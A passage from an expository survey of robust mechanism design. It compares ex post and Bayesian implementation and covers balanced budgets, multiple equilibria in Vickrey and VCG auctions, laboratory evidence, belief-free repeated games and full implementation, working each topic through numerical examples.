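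| Outcome | Keen Ann, customers in the north | Keen Ann, customers in the south | Reluctant Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop in the north | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Shop in the south | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| No shop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Letting Ann decide meets the case-by-case demand. If she is keen and thinks the customers are in the north with probability p, she expects 3p from the northern site and 3(1 − p) from the southern one. The larger of these is at least 1.5, so she always opens a shop. If she is reluctant, she never does. The outcome is acceptable in every type space, although the site depends on her beliefs.

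No rules give an acceptable outcome in ex post equilibrium. If Ann is keen and the customers are in the north, the shop must go north, because a southern shop would give her 0 and she could get 1 by acting reluctant. Likewise, if the customers are in the south, the shop must go south. But then Ben, knowing that the customers are in the south, would act as though they were in the north and get the site he prefers.

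The proof of the equivalence fails when it combines the choices made under different beliefs into a single rule. If everyone knows where the customers are, one can choose the right site for Ann, and if everyone knows that Ann is keen, one can keep Ben honest by always choosing the same site. Both choices are acceptable, but they contradict each other. This conflict would not arise with a social choice function, which would already specify the site. The example also depends on the ban on lotteries, because a coin toss between the sites would give a keen Ann 1.5 wherever the customers were, and Ben would have no reason to lie.

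### Balanced budgets

When payments must add up to a fixed total, one person's payment can't be set independently of the others'. If three neighbours have to cover the exact cost of a street lamp, a discount for one means a higher bill for the others.

Suppose the lamp costs 12 and each neighbour values it at 0, 2 or 11. Building it is efficient when the values add up to more than 12, which happens when at least one neighbour values it at 11 and at least one other values it at 2 or 11. If the values are independent draws from a known distribution, a mechanism due to d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet builds the lamp exactly when doing so is efficient and balances the budget. Each neighbour pays 4 if the lamp is built. She also receives a bonus equal to the expected effect of her report on the other two neighbours' total benefit, where each one's benefit from the lamp is their value minus 4. To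 fund the bonuses, each neighbour pays half of each other neighbour's bonus.

If the three values are equally likely, the bonus is 2.67 for reporting 0, 3.33 for reporting 2 and 1.56 for reporting 11. A neighbour's expected benefit plus her bonus equals the expected benefit of the whole group, so she does best to report the truth, which leads to the efficient decision. But the bonuses are averages over the assumed distribution. A neighbour with value 11 who is sure that the other two also have value 11 knows that the lamp will be built whatever she reports, so she would report 2 and collect 3.33 instead of 1.56.

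Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, shows that no choice of payments can remove this dependence. With more than two people, no anonymous mechanism is efficient, balances the budget and makes truth-telling optimal for every distribution from which the values might be independently drawn. A mechanism is anonymous if it ignores people's names, so that people in the same position pay the same.

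The contradiction is easiest to see under the stronger requirement that truth be best at every profile of values:

- If all three neighbours have value 11, each pays 4. A neighbour who reported 0 instead would not stop the lamp from being built, so her payment must still be 4, or someone would lie to get the lower payment. At the profile (0, 11, 11) the neighbour with value 0 therefore pays 4, and so do the other two.
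- If all three have value 0, nobody pays. A neighbour who reported 11 would still not get the lamp, so her payment must remain 0. At (11, 0, 0), then, nobody pays anything either. It follows that a neighbour who faces one person with value 0 and one with value 11 can avoid any payment by reporting 0. If her value is 2, she will do that unless the truth costs her at most 2. If it is 11, she could report 2 and still get the lamp, so the truth must cost her at most 2 as well. At (0, 11, 11) each neighbour with value 11 therefore pays at most 2.

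The two conclusions cannot both hold, because Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that budgets cannot balance when truth-telling must be a dominant strategy. Hellwig's longer proof needs only independent draws from a common distribution, and gets the same inequalities from distributions close to the extremes. If nearly everyone is expected to have value 0, for example, a person's report matters only in the rare event that somebody else has a positive value, so her incentives depend on the most likely such event.

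So each known distribution of independent values has an efficient, balanced equilibrium, but no single anonymous payment rule works for all of them. The two demands therefore differ for this family of beliefs, but a counterexample to the equivalence has to cover every type space. Bergemann and Morris report that the equivalence fails in some environments with balanced budgets.

Suppose each agent has finitely many payoff types, and the designer fixes the decision at each payoff profile and leaves only the payments open. The equivalence then holds again in two cases.

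Ex post equilibrium and equilibrium under every belief are equivalent, for example, when there are only two agents. For any given total, one agent's payment determines the other's, so there is only one number to choose at each profile. Each incentive constraint limits how much this number can change when one agent's report changes. If no choice of numbers meets all the constraints, some chain of constraints leads from a profile back to itself and adds up to a contradiction. One can then build a type space along this chain, giving each type a firm belief about the opponent at that link. The same contradiction arises in this type space, so the case-by-case requirement fails as well.

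The other case is when every agent has at most two payoff types, say low and high. Take the common prior that is uniform over the profiles with an even number of high types. Any single lie turns such a profile into one with an odd number. Adding up all agents' incentive constraints combines their payments into totals that the balanced budget fixes, which leaves a condition on the decision rule alone. The uniform prior over the odd profiles gives another such condition. Together with each agent's own constraints when the others' types are known, these conditions guarantee balanced ex post payments. A counterexample therefore needs at least three agents, at least one of whom has three or more payoff types.

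A designer who insists on dominant strategies can let the budget run a surplus. In the Clarke–Groves mechanism, a neighbour pays extra if she is pivotal, meaning that her influence changes the decision. At (0, 0, 11) the lamp is not built, because the values add up to only 11. If either neighbour with value 0 had instead reported 4, which is her share of the cost, the lamp would have been built, and the other two would have had a combined net gain of 3. Each neighbour with value 0 therefore pays 3, and the group loses 6 without getting a lamp. The group cannot simply hand the money back, because refunds that depended on the reports in the wrong way would give neighbours a reason to misreport.

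This matters much less for large groups. Hellwig lets the cost grow in proportion to the number of people and shows that the total surplus converges to zero in probability. A person can be pivotal only if the group's total value is within a fixed distance of the cost, which becomes unlikely as the group grows. The result assumes that nobody can opt out, so some people may have to pay for a public good they do not want.

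### Asking for fewer beliefs

If robustness to all beliefs is too restrictive, a designer can require robustness to only some of them. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021), in *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design*, associate each type with a set of beliefs and require truthful reporting to be optimal under every belief in the set. This is the usual Bayesian condition when each set contains one belief, and the ex post condition when each set contains all beliefs.

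Their main example starts from a benchmark belief π and includes every mixture that puts weight 1 − ε on π and weight ε on any other belief. For every possible lie, truth must then satisfy

(expected gain from truth over the lie under π) ≥ (ε/(1 − ε)) · (largest gain from the lie over truth at any profile).

A small ε can matter more than one would expect. In a first-price auction with two bidders and uniform values, each bids half her value in equilibrium. Suppose a bidder with value 0.6 instead bids as though her value were 0.6 − δ. Under the uniform belief, this lowers her expected payoff by δ²/2. But if her rival's value is low enough, she still wins and pays δ/2 less.

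| Value she imitates | Expected loss under the benchmark | Largest possible gain | Largest ε at which truth survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.05 | about 0.09 |
| 0.59 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | about 0.01 |

In general, ε/(1 − ε) cannot exceed δ. Since she can make δ as small as she likes, telling the truth is at least as good for her as every lie only if ε is zero. Lopomo and colleagues prove a similar general result for a continuum of types and smooth utility. If the sets of beliefs overlap enough, as when every type has the same small neighbourhood of beliefs, every auction that is monotone in types and meets their condition is ex post incentive compatible. For such auctions, allowing for a slight error in beliefs has the same effect as allowing for all beliefs.

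The overlap also limits the use of side bets like those in Carroll's example, where the seller took the buyers' entire surplus. In a related model of surplus extraction, Lopomo and colleagues find that when beliefs fully overlap, the designer can do no more than offer a single contract.

The requirement of monotonicity is essential, as Jehiel and colleagues show with an example. They also consider beliefs near a benchmark, though they attribute the uncertainty to the designer, whereas Lopomo and colleagues attribute it to the agents. In the example, a project is worth θ₁(3θ₂ − 1) to agent 1, and the designer wants to carry it out whenever θ₁ is at least some cutoff, say 0.5. She charges agent 1 what the project would be worth to an agent at the cutoff, 0.5(3θ₂ − 1). Agent 1's profit from the project is then

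(θ₁ − 0.5)(3θ₂ − 1).

If agent 1 thinks θ₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, the second factor is 0.5 on average. She wants the project when θ₁ is above 0.5 and not when it is below, as the designer intends. The same is true under any belief that puts the average of θ₂ above 1/3, so the designer can misjudge her belief considerably without changing this result. Agent 2 cannot gain by lying, because her report affects only agent 1's payment.

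But if θ₂ turns out to be 0.2, agent 1 with type 0.7 loses 0.08 and regrets telling the truth. No other payments could prevent such regret at every profile, because when θ₂ is 0, the project is worth less to higher types of agent 1, yet the designer wants to give it to exactly those types. This rule is locally robust but not ex post implementable. The theorem of Lopomo and colleagues does not apply to it because the rule violates monotonicity at low values of θ₂.

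Requiring robustness to fewer beliefs again doesn't help when private information has several dimensions. Jehiel and colleagues study two agents choosing between two alternatives, with payments and with values that are bilinear in the agents' types. If each agent's information has two or more dimensions, then for almost all such values no regular allocation rule is locally robust, even if payments may depend on reported beliefs. Roughly, a regular rule responds smoothly to every agent's information. The result extends the earlier impossibility theorem for ex post equilibrium to much smaller sets of beliefs.

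The difference between the example and the theorem comes down to inequalities and equations. Monotonicity is an inequality, so if it holds with room to spare on average, it still holds after a small change in beliefs. Incentive compatibility also requires an equation. If we follow an agent's equilibrium payoff through a loop of types that returns to its starting point, the changes must add up to zero. Let L(θ₂) be this sum for agent 1 when agent 2's type is θ₂. Its average under the benchmark belief must be zero, and so must its average after the designer moves a little probability ε to one particular θ₂:

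(1 − ε) · (average of L under the benchmark) + ε · L(θ₂) = 0.

The first term is zero, so L(θ₂) must be zero for every θ₂. This equation holds automatically when types are one-dimensional, because a loop then retraces its own path, but almost no values satisfy it when types have more dimensions.

Jehiel and colleagues conclude that designers may have to let outcomes depend at least slightly on beliefs, and they cite work by Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn and Stephen Morris in which such outcomes come close to the ideal. This dependence is relevant to goals with several acceptable outcomes, such as the one Ann and Ben could achieve only by letting the site depend on Ann's beliefs. Kunimoto, Saran and Serrano (2025), in *Rationalizable Incentives*, find that such goals need incentive conditions much weaker than the Bayesian conditions when players may take any rationalizable action, meaning one that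 survives repeated removal of actions that are never best responses.

Using beliefs does not always help the designer, however. Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, consider a designer who knows the distribution of agents' preferences but not their beliefs, and judges each mechanism by its worst expected result. Beliefs do not affect her payoff directly, so she would ask about them only to loosen the incentive constraints. They show that she gains nothing by asking about beliefs when agents with the same preferences are all most tempted by the same lie, whatever their beliefs, and the set of possible types is rich enough to include one whose incentives summarise those of the rest. For votes between two alternatives, they find that dominant-strategy rules, which are generalised forms of majority voting, are optimal under a regularity condition. When agents with the same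 preferences are tempted by different lies, the designer can sometimes do better by treating those agents differently.

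## Why auctions can have many ex post equilibria

A mechanism with a good ex post equilibrium may also have bad ones. In a second-price auction with private values, truthful bidding is an equilibrium under every belief, but there is another in which the same bidder always wins and pays nothing.

Suppose three bidders each value a painting at between 0 and 1. Whatever their values, bidder 1 bids 1 and bidders 2 and 3 bid 0. Bidder 1 wins and pays the highest losing bid, which is 0, so she cannot do better. To win, bidder 2 or 3 would have to bid at least 1 and pay 1, and the painting is never worth more than that to either of them. This holds at every profile of values, so the strategies form an ex post equilibrium.

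If the values are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6, truthful bidding would give the painting to bidder 2 for 0.6. In this equilibrium, bidder 1 gets it for free, despite valuing it 0.7 less than bidder 2 does. With independent uniform values, the seller's expected revenue falls from 1/2 to 0, and the winner's expected value falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

### Every equilibrium with three or more bidders

Blume and Heidhues (2004), in *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction*, characterised all the equilibria of the second-price auction with at least three bidders and independent private values. Blume, Heidhues and colleagues (2006; final version 2009), in *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction*, extended the result to auctions of several identical units.

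For a single item, there is an equilibrium in which one bidder bids the highest possible value or more and everyone else bids 0, as in the example. The only other equilibria have a threshold b. Anyone whose value is at least b bids that value. Anyone whose value is below b bids 0, except for one particular bidder, who bids b. A threshold of 0 gives truthful bidding.

Suppose b = 0.5 and bidder 1 bids the threshold. If the values are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, she wins and pays nothing, and bidder 2 would have to pay 0.5, more than his value, to outbid her. She runs no risk by bidding above her own value, because her rivals never bid between 0 and 0.5. The threshold can even raise the seller's revenue. If bidder 2's value is 0.8 instead of 0.4, he wins and pays 0.5, whereas under truthful bidding he would have paid 0.3.

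However, with three bidders and uniform values, a threshold of b lowers the seller's expected revenue by b⁴/2. It also lowers the winner's expected value by b⁴/4, because the painting goes to the wrong bidder only if all three values are below b.

| Threshold | Expected revenue | Winner's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (truthful bidding) | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 0.5 | 0.469 | 0.734 |
| 0.8 | 0.295 | 0.648 |
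| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

Two bidders have many more equilibria. For example, bidder 1 might bid 0.6 whenever her value is between 0.4 and 0.6, while bidder 2 bids 0.4 when his value is in the same range, and both bid truthfully otherwise. A third bidder would break this equilibrium. If his value is 0.5, he wants to bid more than 0.4, because bidder 1's value may be low and he could then profitably beat bidder 2's bid of 0.4. But his bid may become the price bidder 1 pays, so she can no longer safely bid 0.6 when her value is 0.45. If the range starts at 0, the third bidder has no such opportunity, because bidder 1 never bids less than the top of the range.

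When several identical units are for sale, the same threshold must apply to all of them. In the extreme equilibria, the number of bids at or above the highest possible value equals the number of units, and the bidders can divide these bids among themselves in any way. With two identical prints, for example, bidders 1 and 2 can each bid 1 for one print and 0 for the other, while bidder 3 bids 0 for both. Bidders 1 and 2 then each get a print for free. Blume and colleagues note that all of these equilibria are ex post.

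### Adding a reserve price

Blume and Heidhues also found that the auction has only one equilibrium when there is an effective reserve price, one that some bidders' values may fall below. In that equilibrium, bidders stay out if their value is below the reserve and bid truthfully if it is above.

Suppose the reserve is 0.1. Bidder 1 can no longer bid 1 regardless of her value, because with a value of 0.05 she would pay 0.1, so she stays out when her value is below the reserve. This gives bidder 2, whose value is 0.5, a reason to bid, since he might get the painting for as little as 0.1. Bidder 3 has the same reason, so the two may compete. Their bids can then set the price for bidder 1, who has to stop bidding far above her value. Blume and colleagues describe this as contagion, and it continues until everyone with a value above the reserve bids truthfully.

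The argument needs a third bidder. With only two, bidder 1 could bid 1 whenever her value was at least 0.1, bidder 2 could bid 0.1 whenever his value was at least 0.1, and neither would gain by deviating.

In theory, even a tiny reserve price is enough to leave only one equilibrium. Revenue may be zero without a reserve, but it is about 1/2 with a reserve of 0.01 and uniform values. The incentives behind this result can be very weak, however. Suppose bidder 1 bids 1 whenever her value is at least 0.01 and the others stay out. Bidder 2, with a value of 0.5, would gain only 0.01 × 0.49 = 0.0049 on average by bidding truthfully.

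Uniqueness also depends on what the bidders believe. Suppose the reserve is 0.1 but everyone is certain that bidder 1's value is at least 0.2. Bidder 1 can then always bid 1 and get the painting for 0.1 while the others stay out. They have no reason to bid, because they know she will never stay out. The proof of uniqueness rules this out by assuming that every value from 0 to the maximum may occur.

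A reserve of 0.1 therefore leaves only one ex post equilibrium when values can be anywhere between 0 and 1, but some type spaces with the same possible values still have bad equilibria. To remove the bad equilibrium in this example, the seller would have to set the reserve above 0.2. To choose that reserve, she would need to know what the bidders believe about each other, and the second-price auction was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

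### Discarding weakly dominated strategies

A common reply is that sensible bidders would not play the bad equilibria. If a bidder's value is 0.6, a bid of 0 is weakly dominated, because a truthful bid never does worse and sometimes does better. If nobody uses weakly dominated strategies, only truthful bidding remains in the standard private-value auction. Blume and colleagues mention that Tan and Yilankaya found an exception, in which bidders must pay to take part and some asymmetric equilibria are undominated.

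However, a weakly dominated bid may earn a bidder as much as any other bid in equilibrium. Against a bid of 1, bidder 2 loses whether he bids 0 or 0.6, so experience gives him no reason to change. Velez and Brown (2019, revised 2026) point out in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* that people in experiments often fail to find dominant strategies and keep playing dominated ones. They therefore propose a milder test, which an equilibrium passes if it is the limit of behaviour in which people make mistakes but choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often.

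Suppose bids are whole numbers, bidder 1's value is 3, bidder 2's value is 2, and both know this. Bidder 1 bids 3, and bidder 2 bids 1 or 2 with equal probability. The seller then gets 1 instead of 2 half the time. This equilibrium passes the test because bidder 2 loses with either bid.

Velez and Brown find that no inefficient equilibrium of the second-price auction passes the test, so it excludes the one in which bidder 1 always gets the painting. Whether low-revenue equilibria pass depends on the bidders' information. None do if each bidder thinks that the highest rival value might be one unit below her own and might also be one unit above it, where such values exist, however unlikely she thinks this is. With these beliefs, a lie that would otherwise be harmless to her could reduce her payoff.

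Excluding weakly dominated strategies rules out far fewer equilibria when values are interdependent, because truthful reporting is then not dominant. *Inefficient ex-post equilibria in efficient auctions* (Birulin, 2003) shows that an English auction for a single object with two asymmetric bidders has a continuum of inefficient ex post equilibria in undominated strategies. The paper extends this result to the generalised Vickrey auction and to every other auction that has an efficient ex post equilibrium.

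One can construct such equilibria in the earlier example, where the item is worth θ₁ + θ₂/2 to bidder 1 and θ₂ + θ₁/2 to bidder 2, and the winner pays 1.5 times the lower report. Let both bidders report truthfully unless their type is between 0.4 and 0.6. In that range, bidder 1 reports (1.2 + θ₁)/3, which is at least 0.53, and bidder 2 reports (0.8 + θ₂)/3, which is at most 0.47. If both types are in the range, bidder 1 always wins. Her profit is

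θ₁ + θ₂/2 − 1.5 · (0.8 + θ₂)/3 = θ₁ − 0.4,

which is never negative. If bidder 2 outbid her, his profit would be θ₂ − 0.6, which is never positive. A similar check shows that neither bidder has regrets when only one type, or neither, is in the range.

Suppose the types are 0.42 and 0.58. The item is worth 0.71 to bidder 1 and 0.79 to bidder 2, but bidder 1 wins it and pays 0.69. Bidder 2 would have to pay 0.81 to win it.

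These reports are not weakly dominated. With type 0.42, bidder 1 certainly wants to beat any report below 0.28 and lose to any report above about 0.61. Between these limits, whether she wants to win depends on bidder 2's actual type, which may differ from his report, so her report of 0.54 does better than the truth in some cases and worse in others. With private values, both limits equal her true type, so only the truthful report is undominated. Slightly varying the ends of the range from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a continuum of equilibria.

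According to Chung and Ely, most ex post equilibria of the generalised Vickrey auction are inefficient, but repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated strategies sometimes leaves only the efficient one.

### Auctions for several different goods

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to multiple different goods. Bidders report a value for every bundle of goods, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each bidder pays the amount by which her presence reduces the total value the others get, according to their reports. With private values, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. But with 50 goods, each bidder would have to report more than a quadrillion numbers, so bidders have a practical reason to bid on only some bundles.

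In *Bundling Equilibrium in Combinatorial Auctions*, Holzman, Kfir-Dahav and colleagues (2002) study when it is an equilibrium for everyone to bid truthfully on a certain family of bundles and ignore the rest. The family must contain the complement of each of its bundles and the union of any two that do not overlap. If rivals bid only on bundles in such a family, the goods they leave over also form a bundle in the family, so a bidder never needs to bid on anything else.

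For example, with goods A, B and C, everyone can bid on A alone, on B and C together, and on all three. If they bid only on A and on all three, a bidder who wanted B and C might regret not having bid on that pair when a rival wins A.

Holzman and Monderer (2004), in *Characterization of ex post equilibrium in the VCG combinatorial auctions*, prove that these are the only ex post equilibria when there are three or more potential buyers. This is consistent with Blume and Heidhues's result because Holzman and Monderer use a stricter definition, which requires the strategies to remain an equilibrium whichever bidders take part. If bidder 1 doesn't take part, for example, bidders 2 and 3 will regret bidding 0. With a single good, only truthful bidding meets the stricter definition, but with several goods many other equilibria do too.

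These equilibria can be very inefficient. In an example from Rozen and Smorodinsky, each bidder wants one particular good and values any bundle containing it at 1, except the set of all goods, which she values slightly more, say at 1.01. With ten bidders who want ten different goods, truthful bids give everyone the good she wants, for a total value of 10. If they all bid only on the full set, one of them gets everything and the total is 1.01. But the seller then collects 1.01, whereas she collects nothing under truthful bidding, because no bidder's presence reduces the value the others get.

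Rozen and Smorodinsky show that in these equilibria the total value falls by at most a factor of the number of bidders. They also find that the extra equilibria disappear if players may have any preferences over the outcomes. These extra equilibria rely on everyone knowing each player's favourite outcome in advance, which in an ordinary auction is getting all the goods.

### Evidence from the laboratory

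*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom, 2003) investigates whether extra equilibria matter in practice. It compares two mechanisms for public decisions, both of which make truthful reporting a dominant strategy. The final version, with Takehiko Yamato as a fourth author, appeared in 2006.

One was the pivotal mechanism, the Clarke–Groves mechanism from the street-lamp example, which has many Nash equilibria. Suppose a project would benefit one person by 5 and cost another 2, and goes ahead if their reports add up to more than zero. If they report −1 and −6, the project does not go ahead, although it would benefit them by 3 in total. Neither gains by changing their report. The first person would have to pay 6, the other's reported loss, for a project worth only 5 to them, and the second doesn't want the project.

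The other was a Groves mechanism for people who each have a favourite level of a public good. Any lie moves the chosen level away from the one that is best for the liar after payments, so truthful reporting is the only Nash equilibrium.

The subjects played in pairs and saw only payoff tables, so a complicated description of the rules could not confuse them. They chose their dominant strategy clearly more often in the mechanism with one equilibrium. This is consistent with people being drawn to extra equilibria, but the mechanisms also differ in how often lying lowers a subject's payoff. Subjects may have been more careful when mistakes cost them money.

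In a later test, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, had 160 subjects divide 20 units of a good in pairs. Each subject had an ideal amount, which both members of the pair could see. Under the uniform rule, people who ask for 5 and 17 get 5 and 15, but if both ask for at most 10, or both for at least 10, they get 10 each. Asking for one's ideal amount is a dominant strategy. But it is also an equilibrium for both to ask for 10, because if one person asks for 10, they get 10 each whatever the other asks for.

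When subjects reported simultaneously, only 35 percent of reports were truthful, and both subjects were truthful in only 14 percent of pairs. Yet 47 percent of pairs were in a Nash equilibrium. So in a third of all pairs, the subjects were best-responding to each other even though at least one had made a weakly dominated report.

Removing the bad equilibria helped only a little. Brown and colleagues had some subjects report one after the other, a version in which every perfect equilibrium leads to the intended division. In that version, 54 percent of pairs reached the intended division, compared with 49 percent under simultaneous reporting. When subjects reported simultaneously but could first watch each other's tentative reports, 74 percent of pairs reached it, even though this version has the same bad equilibria as the original. Feedback seems to have mattered more than the number of equilibria.

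Velez and Brown also reanalysed data from a second-price auction experiment that James Andreoni and colleagues published in 2007. Bidders played with the same values under two conditions:

| | Bidders know only their own value | Bidders know all values |
|---|---|---|
| Bids equal to value | 68% | 51% |
| Auctions where the price equals the second-highest value | 67% | 37% |
| Average revenue compared with the second-highest value | almost equal | 7.4% higher |

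Bidders who knew all the values departed from the truth more often, as expected if people deviate when it seems safe. But revenue rose instead of falling. Losing bidders bid too much, which Andreoni and colleagues attributed to spite. Such overbidding can also be an equilibrium, because a losing bidder who knows the winner's value can push the price up towards it without winning. The data are therefore better evidence of untruthful play than of the particular equilibria in which the seller earns nothing.

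### Repeated games

Suppose two bidders meet in a second-price auction every week and their private values never change. In odd weeks bidder 1 bids 1 and bidder 2 bids 0, and in even weeks they swap. Each week's bids form an ex post equilibrium and have no effect on later weeks, so the whole arrangement is an equilibrium whatever the bidders believe. Schedules in which bidder 1 wins three weeks in ten, or nine in ten, are equilibria for the same reason, so a wide range of payoffs is possible.

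Hörner and Lovo (2009), in *Belief-Free Equilibria in Games with Incomplete Information*, study this kind of robustness in two-player repeated games. Payoffs depend on a fixed state (j, k). Player 1 knows only j, player 2 knows only k, and both see all past actions. In a belief-free equilibrium, the strategies would form a subgame-perfect equilibrium in every state even if both players knew the state. Each player's strategy is therefore a best response after every history in every state, so neither player needs to infer the other's type from past actions.

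Hörner and Lovo describe the possible payoffs with two conditions. Let v₁ʲᵏ be player 1's average payoff in state (j, k).

- **Individual rationality.** For every k and all probabilities p_j on player 1's types, Σ p_j v₁ʲᵏ ≥ b₁ᵏ(p). Here b₁ᵏ(p) is what player 1 can guarantee herself in one round of the game whose payoffs are averaged over j with weights p_j. An analogous condition holds for player 2.
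- **Incentive compatibility.** Some distribution of actions in each state produces the payoffs, and neither player would ever gain by acting like a different type.

The first condition must hold for every p because player 2 doesn't know j when he punishes player 1. Punishing one of her types harshly may require him to be lenient with another.

Every belief-free equilibrium satisfies both conditions. Conversely, if the players are patient enough, they can achieve any payoffs in the interior of the set that the conditions define in a belief-free equilibrium. If the set has an interior, it contains a continuum of payoffs, and robustness to beliefs does not select among them. As in the folk theorems for ordinary repeated games, patient players can sustain many outcomes by threatening to punish anyone who deviates.

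It is hard to get players to follow the plan when they think the other player has lied about their type. Hörner and Lovo solve this by having players report their types every round. A player who thinks the latest report is false still expects a true one next round, so she would rather follow the plan for one round than face a long punishment.

Repetition can produce belief-free equilibria even when the one-shot game has no ex post equilibrium. In one of Hörner and Lovo's examples, two players play a prisoner's dilemma, but only player 1 knows which action is cooperation and which is defection. The one-shot game has no ex post equilibrium because player 2's best action depends on a state he does not know. The repeated game, however, has a large set of belief-free equilibria.

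Other games have no ex post equilibrium. In the following game, only player 1 knows the state. She chooses U or D, and player 2 chooses L or R. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| State | U, L | U, R | D, L | D, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, −4 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 10, −4 |

If player 2 knew the state, he could guarantee himself at least 0, so a belief-free equilibrium must give him at least 0 in each state. The outcome that gives him −4 can then occur at most a fifth of the time, so player 1 gets at most 10/5 + 4/5 = 2.8. But player 1 can ignore her information and choose U or D with equal probability. If player 2 chooses L a fraction q of the time, she gets 0.5 + 5q in state 1 and 5.5 − 5q in state 2. These add up to 6, so she gets at least 3 in one of the states, which is more than 2.8. No belief-free equilibrium exists, because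 player 2 can protect himself only if he learns the state, and player 1 does better by hiding it.

Such equilibria can also fail to exist when both players know their own payoffs. In another of Hörner and Lovo's examples, each player may be ordinary or stubborn. An ordinary player gets 3 from her own favourite outcome and 1 from the other player's. A stubborn player facing an ordinary one can secure her favourite outcome almost three quarters of the time. An ordinary player could pretend to be stubborn, so when two ordinary players meet, each must get nearly 2.25 to have no reason to pretend. Together they would need about 4.5, but their payoffs can add up to at most 4.

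Most auctions avoid both problems if bids can be as high as the highest possible value. Bidders can take turns winning at a price below the lowest possible value, so each makes a profit whatever their types. Either bidder can also reduce the other's profit to zero by bidding the highest possible value, without knowing anything about the other's type.

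## How richer beliefs bring back bad equilibria

A designer who is worried about bad equilibria can look for a mechanism in which every equilibrium gives the desired outcome, which economists call full implementation. Full implementation can be easier with ex post equilibrium than with Bayesian equilibrium, even though ex post equilibrium is the more demanding concept. A more demanding concept makes partial implementation harder, because partial implementation only needs one good equilibrium to exist. But full implementation also requires that no bad strategy profile be an equilibrium, and a more demanding concept rules out more of the bad profiles.

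### An example with common interests

Bergemann and Morris (2003), in *Robust Implementation*, illustrate this with two agents who always agree about which of four outcomes is best. Each agent has payoff type L or H and knows only her own. Both receive the same payoff:

| Types of agents 1 and 2 | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, L | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| L, H | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| H, L | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
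| H, H | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The designer wants the outcome that pays 3. If she asks the agents for their types, telling the truth is an ex post equilibrium, since neither can get more than 3. But both agents always lying is also an ex post equilibrium. When both have type L, they report H and get outcome d, which pays 1. If only one switched to the truth, the outcome would be b or c, which pays 0. The same happens at every other pair of types.

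To remove this equilibrium, the designer can let agent 1 add "truth" or "lie" to her report to indicate whether she thinks agent 2 is being honest. If she says "lie", the mechanism reverses agent 2's report.

| Agent 1's message | Agent 2 reports L | Agent 2 reports H |
|---|---|---|
| L, "truth" | a | b |
| H, "truth" | c | d |
| L, "lie" | b | a |
| H, "lie" | d | c |

Each column contains all four outcomes, so agent 1 can get any outcome she wants if she knows what agent 2 will report. In a pure ex post equilibrium, her message must still be best once she knows agent 2's type, and therefore his report. So she must get 3 at every pair of types. There are two such equilibria, and both give the right outcome. Either agent 2 is always honest and agent 1 says "truth", or he always lies and she says "lie".

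This result holds only for pure strategies. Suppose agent 2 chooses his report by tossing a coin, while agent 1 reports her true type but tosses a coin to choose between "truth" and "lie". Each then has an expected payoff of 1.5 at every pair of types, and neither can do better by changing strategy, although the outcome is wrong half the time.

### Two groups with different conventions

Even with pure strategies, the bad outcomes return once the type space is richer. Suppose each agent belongs to group A or group B. In group A, agent 2 tells the truth and agent 1 says "truth". In group B, agent 2 lies and agent 1 says "lie". Agent 1 always reports her own type correctly. Each agent knows only their own group, and the two belong to the same group with probability 1 − ε. Their payoff types are independent of their groups and equally likely to be L or H. Each agent therefore has four possible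 types, one for each combination of group and payoff type.

Let ε be 0.1, and consider an agent 1 from group A with payoff type L:

| Her message | Payoff if agent 2 is in A | Payoff if agent 2 is in B | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, "truth" | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| L, "lie" | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| H, "truth" | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| H, "lie" | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

She does best to follow her group's convention, and so does agent 2, who expects 2.7 from following his and 0.3 from breaking it. The strategies therefore form a Bayesian equilibrium, but the outcome is wrong whenever the agents come from different groups, which happens with probability ε. Bergemann and Morris have a small ε in mind, but the same strategies are an equilibrium for any ε below one half, so the outcome can be wrong almost half the time.

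Each group's convention is an ex post equilibrium, but the combination is not. An agent 1 from group A would regret saying "truth" if she learned that agent 2 was from group B, but she says it anyway because she only needs to do well on average. A proof that every ex post equilibrium is good therefore gives the designer little assurance about players who maximise their expected payoffs, because it covers only strategies that leave nobody with regrets, and these players may have no reason to restrict themselves to those.

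Both groups in this example have the same beliefs about payoff types. Every agent thinks the other is equally likely to have type L or H, everyone knows this, and so on at every higher level. A designer who asked the agents only about such beliefs couldn't tell the groups apart. Members of the two groups differ in which group they expect the other agent to belong to, and so in how they expect that agent to behave.

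Bad equilibria can also arise without groups. Bergemann and Morris mention that some priors over payoff types are enough if an agent lies with only one of her types. Suppose the agents have the same payoff type with probability 0.8, with L and H equally likely. Agent 2 always reports L. Agent 1 sends "L, truth" if her type is L, which leads to outcome a, and "H, lie" if it is H, which leads to outcome d. Each agent's expected payoff is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and no other message would give either of them more than 0.8. These strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium, but the outcome is wrong whenever the types differ.

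Bergemann and Morris prove that, in this example, every finite mechanism has a bad equilibrium on some finite type space. The designer can reward an agent for exposing a lie only with one of the four outcomes, and each of these is the right outcome at some pair of types. The rewards therefore create new equilibria, some of them bad.

### Ex post monotonicity

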